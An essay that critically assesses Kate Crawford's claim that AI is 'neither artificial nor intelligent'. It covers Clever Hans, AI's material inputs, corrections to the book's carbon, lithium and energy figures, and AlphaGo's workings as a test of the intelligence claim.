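# "Neither artificial nor intelligent": Kate Crawford's material account of AI

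## Clever Hans and the meaning of the slogan

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), the scholar Kate Crawford argues that artificial intelligence is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The phrase has since become a slogan that writers on AI ethics use to counter large claims about the technology. Crawford starts from what AI consists of and whom it burdens, whereas many accounts start from what the programs can do, such as translate, recognise a face or win at Go. Her approach can be called material framing. She describes AI as an industry that depends on extraction, by which she means taking minerals, energy, labour or data while others bear the burden. The slogan fits poorly with capability-focused safety research, which judges danger by what AI systems can do and what they pursue, and takes little interest in what they consist of.

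Crawford is a professor at the University of Southern California and holds a visiting chair in AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, one of the first organisations to study the social effects of AI. She also knew the industry from the inside, since she was a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research when the book came out. According to her website, the book has since been translated into fourteen languages.

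The book grew out of a drawing. In 2016 Crawford and Vladan Joler, a professor at the art academy in Novi Sad, tried to sketch everything it takes to make an Amazon Echo work. (The Echo is a small cylindrical speaker that answers spoken requests.) In 2018 they published *Anatomy of an AI System*, a very large diagram with an essay in twenty-one parts. It follows one Echo through "birth, life and death", from lithium in the ground through smelting, component manufacture, assembly, shipping and years of home use to an electronics dump. The diagram tracks material resources, human labour and data together. The customer is also an input, because Amazon keeps the spoken questions to improve its software, so Crawford and Joler describe the Echo's owner as simultaneously a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product. They also calculate that a child in a Congolese mine would have to work for more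 than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, made in one day of 2018. Because this compares a wage with the daily growth of a fortune, it measures inequality of wealth more than inequality of pay.

Crawford told MIT Technology Review (2021) that the Echo project led her to treat the whole industry the same way, which took five years.

### The horse and the questioner

The book opens with the story of a horse called Hans. Around 1900 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, taught Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could apparently add and subtract, tell the time, name the day of the week, tell musical tones apart and spell words from a table of letters. By 1904 he was famous well beyond Germany, and von Osten presented him as proof that animals can reason.

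Crawford writes on page 2 that the German board of education then set up a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf and his assistant Oskar Pfungst. But Stumpf explains in the introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) that the group "had been delegated by no one". Thirteen men signed its report, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and two retired army officers. Pfungst was not among them. They had investigated only whether von Osten or anyone else was deliberately signalling to the horse, and they found no such signals. This matters slightly for Crawford's argument, because she counts official validation among the things that "made" Hans's intelligence, and the commission declined to say whether he could think. Much of the public took its report as an endorsement anyway, which perhaps fits her point better than her own account does.

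Pfungst did his experiments afterwards, in the autumn of 1904. He reasoned that a horse that could read numbers would read them whether or not the questioner knew the answer. So he showed Hans cards with numerals on them, and in some trials made sure that nobody present could see the card. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When Pfungst repeated the same problems with the experimenters knowing the sums, Hans got 29 right.

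Hans was evidently getting a cue from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that the cue was visual. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. When von Osten finished a question, he bent his head and body very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head gave a tiny upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst had learned to make them on purpose, he could get any number of taps he liked without asking a question.

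Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, in which an apparent ability rests on unintended cues from the questioner or the data. It is a standard warning in machine learning, the family of methods that fit a program's behaviour to data or rewards instead of having programmers write it by hand. A model can score well on a test for reasons unrelated to what the test was meant to measure.

Crawford repeats the warning but cares more about a different lesson, and MIT Technology Review rightly describes her as flipping the usual moral. Hans really was doing something remarkable. He was communicating with another species and performing in public, with "considerable patience" as she puts it, and people did not count this as intelligence because it was not arithmetic. (The patience is debatable, since Stumpf mentions that Hans bit Pfungst. Stumpf did, on the other hand, call the horse's perception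 of such small movements "astounding in the highest degree".)

Crawford draws two "myths" from the story (pages 4 and 5). One is that nonhuman systems, whether horses or computers, are analogues of human minds, so enough training will produce something humanlike. The other is that intelligence is a natural thing that exists independently of social and political forces. She finds both in the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said that of course machines can think, since humans can think and are "meat machines". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, thought this view of people was far too simple. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that human expertise relies on unconscious processes, which somebody would have to spell out for a computer.

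Pfungst's control is evidence against the analogy with human minds, at least for this horse and these tasks, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence is a natural kind. Crawford relies on history for that point, chiefly on the use of the concept to justify slavery and eugenics. Under Pfungst's own rule, the test would have settled the matter in von Osten's favour if Hans had given correct answers that no human present knew. Crawford's slogan comes with no such rule, which is part of why it is hard to assess.

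### What "artificial" and "intelligent" mean on page 8

Crawford introduces the slogan after a short survey of definitions. She thinks that any definition of AI shapes in advance how people will value and govern it. For instance, a widely used textbook describes an ideal intelligent agent as one that takes the best possible action in a situation, and she worries that readers will then trust such systems with decisions in medicine or criminal justice. She intends her slogan to frame AI differently.

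"Artificial" ordinarily means made by people rather than occurring in nature. AI is obviously artificial in that sense, and Crawford practically proves it in her next sentence, where she lists fuel, human labour and infrastructure among the ingredients. These don't make AI less artificial, just as concrete doesn't make a dam less artificial.

So she must be denying something else. When the magazine Renewable Matter asked her what "not artificial" means, she answered that AI systems are "profoundly material", whereas people imagine them as immaterial code and algorithms in the cloud. She added that building and maintaining them depends on underpaid labour in the Global South. She is therefore denying that AI is immaterial and that it works without people. Both denials are correct, and few engineers would dispute them, although words like "cloud" make them easy to forget. The informative part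 is how large the burdens are and who bears them, which has to come from her evidence on mines, energy, labour and data rather than from the slogan.

The claim that AI is not intelligent is harder to interpret. Crawford explains on page 8 that no AI system has autonomy or reason, or can tell one thing from another, "without extensive, computationally intensive training" on large datasets, or else predefined rules and rewards. Taken literally, this means only that AI systems depend on these things, as a surgeon depends on years of training, a hospital and electricity. A surgeon who has them can still operate. Similarly, an AI system might discern a good deal once it has been trained, so the explanation is a weaker claim than the slogan it is supposed to explain.

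Crawford may mean that whatever needs this much support cannot be autonomous, and so cannot be intelligent. That would be an odd position for her, because a few pages earlier she faults AI researchers for ignoring that humans are "embodied, relational, and set within wider ecologies". If depending on bodies, other people and an environment is part of human intelligence, then depending on mines and data workers can't by itself rule out intelligence in a machine. She needs another reason, and in interviews she says that the systems only do statistics on a very large scale. Whether that is enough depends on what particular systems do, and the Go program AlphaGo is a good test case.

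Crawford states on page 9 that she will use "AI" for a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", and "machine learning" for the technical methods. The slogan means something very different depending on which of these a reader has in mind.

If "AI" means the industry, then it is true and worth saying that AI is material, but AI is unintelligent only in the way that the steel industry is, which nobody disputes. If "AI" means the methods, or the programs they produce, then "not intelligent" becomes a claim people can argue about, but facts about lithium mining don't settle it. "Not artificial" also becomes weaker, because a learning method is mathematics that somebody devised, and it needs chips and electricity only when somebody runs it. It is hard to find one sense of "AI" that makes both halves of the slogan true and interesting. The slogan is most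 persuasive to a reader who lets the meaning of "AI" shift from the industry to the program halfway through.

Crawford has said that she would have preferred to call the field "complex information processing", Herbert Simon's name for it. That name would certainly reduce some of the excitement about minds, but it would do little for the material framing, since "information processing" draws no more attention to mines and warehouses than "artificial intelligence" does.

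### Swapping the words

The slogan, treated so far as a statement of fact, makes more sense as a deflationary heuristic, a rule of thumb for replacing an inflated word with a plainer description. Near the end of the book, Crawford comes close to giving instructions for using it. After criticizing company ethics principles, which are rarely enforceable and seldom involve the people AI systems harm most, she wants readers to focus "less on ethics and more on power" (page 224). On the next page, she says that when they hear "AI ethics", they should look into the labour conditions of miners, contractors and crowdworkers, the people who do small online tasks for pennies. When they hear "optimization", they should ask whether the tools serve the inhumane treatment of immigrants. When they hear applause for "large-scale automation", they should remember the carbon footprint.

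These substitutions deliberately change the subject to something the speaker left out, rather than translating the speaker's words. "Complex information processing" might mean the same thing as "artificial intelligence", but nobody uses "AI ethics" to mean the working conditions of miners. Some of the substitutions are also better than others. Large-scale automation always uses energy, so the reminder about carbon always applies, but plenty of optimisation has nothing to do with immigrants.

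The rule can be applied to a recent claim by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In a 2026 interview, he said that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Rewritten in Crawford's manner, the claim is roughly that people should buy more of the AI chips Huang sells, that power plants will burn more gas to run them, some of it next to people who live near the data centres, and that the climate will benefit later.

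The rewritten version shows who gains from the advice and who bears the burden first, and that the burden is immediate while the benefit is only promised. It leaves out whether the benefit is likely to arrive. Huang was predicting what the systems will reliably be able to do, and a self-interested prediction can still come true. Someone who stopped at the rewritten version would have good reason to be suspicious but wouldn't know whether AI will help with the climate.

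Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, discuss the same remark but replace the word with the names of specific tools. They say that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and biodiversity monitoring are mainly predictive, and orders of magnitude smaller than the leading AI companies' models. They add that the large language models behind the present building boom use far more energy and have "little proven utility" for climate work. Their evidence for this last point is thin, since it comes from a single study testing such models on ecology. Still, the point can be tested against further evidence, and it addresses the part of Huang's claim that Crawford's rule does not.

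### What writers on AI ethics did with it

The early reception was warm. Sue Curry Jansen and Jeff Pooley used the slogan as the title of their *boundary 2* review, *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*. They write that Crawford's thesis "cuts through the sci-fi hype" and that she shows AI to be "anything but artificial". They also perceptively remark that her main concern is the mystique around the words themselves. This remark supports reading the slogan as a heuristic, though they don't ask what "artificial" would have to mean for the slogan to be true.

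Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, is more careful. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) she reports Crawford's position with approval, but her own claim is only that AI "is not only artificial". About two pages later she calls AI systems "artefacts manufactured by people for some purpose". She has good reason to keep the ordinary sense of "artificial". She wants the people who build and use these systems to answer for them, and her argument depends on the systems having been made by someone, so it would be weakened if "not artificial" caught on in its everyday sense.

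Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in a January 2026 encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label in 1955 for a grant proposal that covered several unrelated problems, and they wanted some distance from Norbert Wiener's rival programme of cybernetics. Bender therefore calls it a marketing term from the start. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match photographs of faces, recommend products and generate text. Putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, but she insists that they are separate, purpose-built systems. That is fair for protein prediction and face matching but less convincing for large language models, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program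 and summarise a contract. If she is right about the term, however, that is a problem for the slogan, because there is no single thing for it to describe. Crawford also sees that the term is loose but welcomes this, saying on page 19 that its breadth gives her licence to consider chips, politics and military power together.

By November 2026 the worry had become practical. Sasha Luccioni, of the Sustainable AI Group in Canada, and Travis LaCroix, of Durham University, share most of Crawford's concerns about energy, labour and concentrated power. Their paper begins with a photograph of graffiti in Montréal that declares war on AI in general. They argue that the trouble with such protest is that "AI" does not refer to a fixed set of things. A speaker may mean a method, a product, a data centre or a superintelligence that does not exist, and may switch between them without noticing. There is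 no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things given that name may share no common nature. In their view, attacking all of it as one thing confirms the hype, because it treats AI as a single, autonomous and very powerful agent, much as the companies like to present it to investors.

Luccioni and LaCroix make a theoretical argument and do not try to measure the effect, so we don't know how much protest adds to anyone's market value. But their warning also applies to Crawford's slogan, whose one grammatical subject is "AI". They recommend naming the algorithm or product at issue. A large language model and a small, efficient program can both look for breast cancer in medical images, but they use vastly different amounts of resources. Some opponents of the industry already focus on something specific, such as data centres, which a city can refuse to permit however people define "AI".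 San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction.

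## What AI is made of, and whether the book's figures hold

A city that halts data centre construction is withholding electricity, one of the things AI runs on. Crawford's account includes three other inputs (minerals, labour and data), and she gives an example of each that readers can picture.

Crawford's example of a mineral is lithium, and she visits Silver Peak, Nevada, a mining town of about 125 people, to see where it comes from (pages 24 to 29). The town is on the edge of a huge underground lake of lithium brine. Pumps bring the brine up into open ponds, where the desert sun dries it out. When Crawford wrote, Silver Peak had the only working lithium mine in the United States. She describes it as "a place where the stuff of AI is made".

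The electricity goes to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The one Crawford describes most closely belongs to the National Security Agency, in Bluffdale, Utah, and she could see it only from a hillside. By one estimate, cooling its computers takes 1.7 million gallons of water a day, in a state short of water. The city agreed to sell the agency water at well below the average rate, hoping for economic growth (pages 44 and 45). This is extraction in her sense, because everyone else who relies on that water bears part of the burden.

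Building ImageNet took both data and labour. It is a collection of more than 14 million pictures that computer scientists led by Fei-Fei Li scraped from the web. Nobody asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. To sort the pictures into categories, the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for piecework that often pays a few cents a task. The field did need these free pictures and cheap labels. In 2012 a neural network trained on part of ImageNet beat its rivals at recognising objects by a wide margin, which did a lot to start the present boom.

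Crawford means that AI is material in this way when she calls it "not artificial". She also claims, on page 31, that AI demands "an enormous amount" of capital, labour and the earth's resources, and whether that is right depends on the numbers.

### One Tesla, 7,360 phones

On page 29, Crawford writes that a smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium and a Tesla Model S about 138 pounds. By these figures, one car contains as much lithium as about 7,360 phones. The ratio is plausible, because the car's battery also stores several thousand times as much energy. She adds that Tesla used half of the world's lithium hydroxide.

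If these numbers are roughly right, most of what comes out of a mine like Silver Peak probably ends up in cars, which is awkward for a chapter about AI. Some goes into phones and laptops, which people would own without AI, and some into backup batteries for data centres, which also handle email and bank transfers. On page 30 Crawford widens her subject from AI to "global computation and commerce", which makes the sentence more accurate.

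Many industries use lithium from the same mine, so someone has to decide how much of the damage to attribute to each. One could divide it by the quantity each industry uses, or estimate how much less lithium would be mined if that industry disappeared. AI's share of the lithium is small by either method. Being unable to run without lithium doesn't make AI's share larger, just as needing steel doesn't make a hospital responsible for the steel industry.

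Much the same is true of the other minerals in the chapter. The rare earth elements dysprosium and neodymium go into phone speakers and electric car motors (page 33). Tin from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where unlicensed miners dive for it with breathing tubes, goes into all kinds of electronics. The suffering Crawford describes on the islands is real whichever product the tin ends up in, but someone who wanted to reduce it would get further by pressing the whole electronics industry than by boycotting a chatbot.

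*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, by the sociologist Paola Tubaro (2025), cites a calculation that has the same difficulty. Adrien Berthelot and colleagues found that running one generative AI service for a year uses the same amount of metals and minerals as making 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of this comes from web servers and users' devices. Whether to count a laptop that somebody bought for other reasons is a matter of convention, and nearly the whole result depends on that choice.

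AI's use of lithium is growing, though. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that the load in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Operators are turning to batteries, including lithium-ion ones, to smooth out these swings. The agency thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If all of it could run at full power for four hours, which is a generous assumption, it would hold about as much energy as the batteries of a million large electric cars, and the world buys well over ten million electric cars a year.

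Some inputs are much easier to attribute to AI. Advanced AI chips have few other uses, which is also why governments see them as a point of control. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of those chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Crawford's chapter would have made a stronger case if it had begun at a memory factory instead of a lithium pond.

Another of the chapter's figures is wrong by simple arithmetic. On page 39 Crawford writes that a mature tree yielded about eleven ounces of the latex that insulated the 1857 transatlantic telegraph cable, and that a single ton of it took around 900,000 trees. But at eleven ounces per tree, 900,000 trees yield roughly 300 tons, slightly more than the 250 tons she gives for the whole cable, so 900,000 is evidently the number of trees needed for the cable rather than for one ton.

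### The model that emitted as much as five cars

The book's best-known number is on page 42, where Crawford puts the carbon dioxide from "a single NLP model" at over 660,000 pounds, as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the part of AI that deals with human language.) Her source, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), gives 626,155 pounds as its largest figure. The difference probably comes from rounding 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons, to 300 metric tons, which is about 661,000 pounds.

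That slip is trivial, but the figure also isn't for a single model, which matters far more. Strubell and colleagues estimated 192 pounds for training one language model, the big version of the Transformer (the design from which today's chatbots descend). Their estimate of 626,155 pounds is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs and keeps those that perform best. David So's team at Google had run such a search and found a design called the Evolved Transformer.

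The estimate was much too high even for the search. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put it at 3.2 metric tons instead of 284, lower by a factor of 88. Most of them, including David So, worked at Google.

The gap can be traced through the numbers. So's team had published how many training steps the search took, 979 million, but not how much energy it used. From this Strubell and colleagues worked out that the search needed 32,623 hours on Google's own processors, called TPUs. That was right, since Patterson and colleagues report 200 of these chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours. But nobody outside Google knew how much power a TPU drew, so Strubell and colleagues converted the work to a machine with eight ordinary graphics chips, whose consumption they could estimate, and arrived at 274,120 hours. That is exactly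 the total if every 300,000 steps take 84 hours, the time the big Transformer needed. They then multiplied the hours by the machine's power, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, and by the average emissions of American electricity.

To save time and money, however, So's team ran the search on small stand-in tasks instead of training full-sized models, and scaled up only the designs that did well. This wasn't obvious from their paper. According to Patterson and colleagues, the estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of nearly five.

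Google had an obvious interest in a low number, and only Google could measure it. But the outsiders' chip-hours agree almost perfectly with the company's, so the correction is hard to dismiss. Patterson and colleagues don't blame the mistake on carelessness. They conclude that researchers should publish their energy use so that nobody has to guess it later, which is close to Crawford's complaint on page 43 that companies keep this information secret.

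Developers also don't repeat the search for every model. Patterson and colleagues compare it to simulating an LED bulb on a supercomputer, which happens once, so it would be odd to count the simulation's emissions again for every bulb sold. Google reused the Evolved Transformer design for its chatbot Meena, which cut training emissions by about 48 metric tons, fifteen times what the search had emitted.

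The same paper includes an estimate that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, emitted 552 metric tons (1.2 million pounds) of carbon dioxide equivalent. This figure would have supported Crawford's argument better than the one she used, since it is nearly twice as large and GPT-3 was trained before her book came out.

| Computation | Estimate from | Metric tons of CO₂ equivalent |
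|---|---|---|
| Training the big Transformer once | Strubell and colleagues | 0.09 |
| Architecture search, as outsiders estimated it | Strubell and colleagues | 284 |
| The same search, from Google's data | Patterson and colleagues | 3.2 |
| Training GPT-3 | Patterson and colleagues | 552 |

None of these figures includes making the chips, and they vary greatly with the model's design and the local power supply, so no single number can represent AI models in general. GShard, a Google translation model with more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, emitted under 5 metric tons because it activated only a small part of itself at a time and ran on cleaner electricity. Tubaro still repeats the five-car figure in 2025 as the footprint of training one large language model.

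### What the forecasters expected and what happened

Patterson and colleagues were right about the search but too relaxed about future energy use. They wrote in 2021 that the "long-feared explosion" in data centre energy use had not happened, because consumption had risen only 6% since 2010 while computing capacity had grown by 550%. Patterson and other Google scientists then published a forecast, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Tubaro objects that training is only part of the footprint, since answering users' queries and keeping the equipment switched on also take energy. Patterson's 2021 paper had quoted an estimate by the chip company Nvidia that 80 to 90% of machine learning work was answering queries.

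Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more. These increases show that the forecast about training implied little about total electricity use, though they don't strictly refute it.

Crawford's forecasts on page 42 err in the other direction and are too high. She cites a Swedish team that expected data centres' electricity demand to grow about fifteenfold by 2030. She doesn't give the starting year, but if it was 2010, when data centres used roughly 200 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), the forecast implies 3,000 in 2030. The IEA puts demand at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects about 950 in 2030, less than a third of that figure. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that starts lower, at 447 terawatt-hours for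 2025, but has demand rising by 26% in 2026 alone, compared with about 14% a year in the IEA's forecast. Even if demand grew from 447 terawatt-hours by 26% every year until 2030, it would stay below 1,500.

She also cites an estimate that the tech sector will cause 14% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. This is harder to check, because it covers phones, computers and networks as well as data centres. The IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 million metric tons in 2035, about 2% of the emissions from electricity generation. At today's level of world emissions, 14% would be more than 7 billion tons, so the rest of the sector would have to emit about twenty times as much as data centres, which seems very unlikely. The agency's newest outlook gives little reason to expect a jump. Its main scenarios changed little from last year's, Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article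 for the website Carbon Brief.

As of 2026, data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, which makes their share 1.7%. Elsewhere the IEA puts it at 1.5%. The IEA expects the share to reach about 3% by 2030, which would be slightly more electricity than Japan uses now.

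However, the impact of data centres varies widely by place. Tubaro notes that they use around 20% of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia. Connections to the American grid are slow, so some developers are building gas power stations on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be powering data centres by 2030. Crawford's question about who bears the burden is a better guide here than the global figure of 1.7%, which doesn't show the effects on people who live beside the gas turbines.

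Total energy use is rising, but energy use per query is falling. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now, so people probably don't need to feel guilty about asking a chatbot simple questions.

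But generating a video, or having an agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If one in a hundred of those searches became a task that needs a thousand times the energy, the 4 terawatt-hours would rise to more than 40. A simple text query uses little energy, but the total is growing, and quoting only one of these facts can make AI look either harmless or ruinous.

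### Paying for chips, labels and books

Capital spending shows AI's physical scale better than any carbon estimate. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI is the reason for the surge.

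The people who prepare the data get very little by comparison. Tubaro quotes an estimate that the market for data work was worth $3.77 billion in 2024, less than 1% of that capital spending, and would grow to $17.1 billion by 2030. Some workers record their voices or label pictures before a model is trained. Others check its answers, or try to provoke harmful ones so that developers can fix them. Still others do work that customers believe the software is doing.

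Pay on Mechanical Turk itself was poor. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. This evidence is old and covers one platform, so it doesn't establish what a labeller earns in 2026.

Tubaro explains why pay tends to stay low. AI companies buy the work from platforms and contractors, which compete on price, and the work can move to countries where labour is cheaper, such as India, Kenya or Venezuela. Most of the workers lack the protections of ordinary employees. Their families and local employers cover part of the costs, which is extraction applied to labour. She also finds that the same countries supply both raw materials and labour. Madagascar, for instance, sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea and does data work for France.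 Her argument is mainly conceptual and relies on published studies and material from governments and international agencies, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

Payment for data has changed more since the book came out. The people whose photographs went into ImageNet got nothing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without payment, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library out of pirated copies. The settlement was for those copies, so it doesn't set a price for training data. If the company had bought and scanned one copy of each book, it would have owed the authors nothing more under this ruling. Crawford's description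 of data as something the industry takes for free needs amending for pirated books, but it still holds for most of the web.

### How much the errors matter

The claim that AI depends on minerals, electricity, labour and data is true despite these errors. It would be true even if AI used a thousandth as much of each.

The amounts in the book are much less reliable, and most of the errors exaggerate the burden: the latex by a factor of about 300, the architecture search by 88, and the Swedish forecast by about three. The lithium arithmetic is correct, but the figures are for cars. Because most of the errors are in the same direction, readers have some reason to distrust the figures they haven't checked. Crawford relied on what outsiders could find out in 2020 and took the architecture search figure from a serious paper, but these pages are not a reliable source today for how much AI consumes.

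"An enormous amount" has nevertheless become a fair description of the spending on AI and, in places like Virginia, of the electricity it uses, but not of the lithium. Crawford's evidence about who carries the burden consists mostly of particular places and working arrangements, such as the water contract in Bluffdale, which don't depend on the wrong number on page 42.

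## AlphaGo and the claim that AI is not intelligent

Better figures for lithium or electricity would not help to assess the slogan's other claim, that AI is not intelligent. Crawford's most direct argument for this claim is about Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

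Crawford attributes wins like AlphaGo's to "statistical analysis at scale", not to magic or the "otherworldly intelligence" that she says it is tempting to imagine (p. 215). In her account, these programs play millions of games, use statistics to find out what leads to winning, and then play millions more. Their moves surprise people because the programs get through far more games than any human can.

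Crawford is reacting to the way DeepMind presented its work. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis called such programs' play "almost alien", and the company's diagram of what a later version had learned shows no machines, workers, investment or carbon footprint (pages 212 and 213). Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism, because it presents AI as magical and its predictions as certain. She has a point, since calling the play "alien" doesn't explain it. But how much her own four-word explanation tells us depends on what the program does.

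### How AlphaGo chooses a move

David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. One neural network proposes moves. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time.

Another network estimates who will win from a given board position. The team first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share an outcome, so the network largely memorised how the games had ended. Its error was 0.19 on positions from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. This made the two errors nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

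A search combines the two networks. Starting from the current board, the program simulates a line of play, and at each turn it picks the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the first network assigned to the move and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 50% and another 5%. The likelier move starts with ten times the bonus, but after 19 tries its bonus has dropped to half the other's. If its results have been no better, the search switches to the less likely move.

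When the line reaches a new position, the program scores it by averaging the judging network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. It then uses that score to update the average for every move that led there. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. It chose its famous 37th move in the second game against Lee this way. According to DeepMind, the program estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand, but still tried it most often in its simulations.

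AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), did without human games. A single network does both jobs, and it begins by playing at random. Because the search picks better moves than the network would pick alone, the network can learn by imitating the search, and a better network then improves the search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. (Crawford says on page 212 that it evaluated more than a thousand options per move, but a Go board has only 361 points. It ran 1,600 simulations per move, many of which began with the same few moves.)

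A game lasts roughly 200 moves, so 4.9 million games contain about a billion positions. Including every position the search examined might bring the total to 1.6 trillion. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, but players would never reach most of them, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how little of the game the training covered. Even if each player had only two sensible moves at every turn, though, a 200-move game could go in about 10^60 ways. After the opening, nearly every position is therefore new to the program, and it has to generalise from the ones in its training.

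Crawford could accept all of this. Statistics involves generalising from samples, so "statistical analysis" is a reasonable name for the training, although it leaves out the search. The weak part of her explanation is "at scale". Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions when it beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. Earlier Go programs also simulated huge numbers of games, but they played at the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo was better mainly because it had learned which moves to consider and how to judge the resulting positions.

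### Does describing the mechanism settle it?

Even if "statistical analysis at scale" described AlphaGo completely, AlphaGo would lack intelligence only if nothing that works by statistics can be intelligent, and Crawford doesn't argue for that on page 215. Lee's brain could likewise be described as electrochemistry at scale, since it consists of about 86 billion nerve cells that pass charged atoms across membranes, but nobody concludes from this that he can't play Go.

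*Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, an essay from Western University, puts the objection in terms of beliefs. It argues that nobody can dissect a brain and find the belief that the sky is blue, or scan a neural network and find the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The claim about networks is too strong. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Still, finding where a model stores a fact doesn't show that the fact was never there.

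Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, is ruder in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, where he lists "just statistics" among the symptoms of denial. He also quotes Crawford's slogan, without naming her, and answers that goal-directed behaviour based on prediction is a significant part of what theorists since William James have meant by intelligence. That reply is fair, but sorting opponents into stages of grief is less helpful, because it offers a reason why they might believe something without addressing whether it is true.

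Describing how something works sometimes shows that it lacks an ability. Pfungst's account of Hans did, because he could test its prediction that a horse following head movements will fail when nobody present knows the answer. Describing Lee's play as "electrochemistry at scale" predicts no particular failure. If "statistical analysis at scale" is to show that a program lacks an ability, it should predict where the program will fail, and the natural prediction is that the program will do badly on anything too unlike its training data.

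### Three definitions of intelligence

Part of the disagreement is just over what "intelligence" means. Crawford, following Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, thinks intelligence belongs to beings with bodies and relationships. By that standard, AlphaGo would not be intelligent even if it won every game. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the textbook she criticises, define intelligence mainly by rational action, so by their definition AlphaGo is highly intelligent, but only at Go.

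Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats intelligence as a function. He considers it "substrate-independent", in the words of an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, meaning that chips can carry it out as well as cells can. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that AI is intelligent "by any reasonable definition". That claim goes too far, since Crawford's definition isn't unreasonable. His own definition is also very broad. He thinks one could make a principled case for dating artificial general intelligence to the 1940s, when the machines he has in mind could do little more than follow a flashlight down a corridor.

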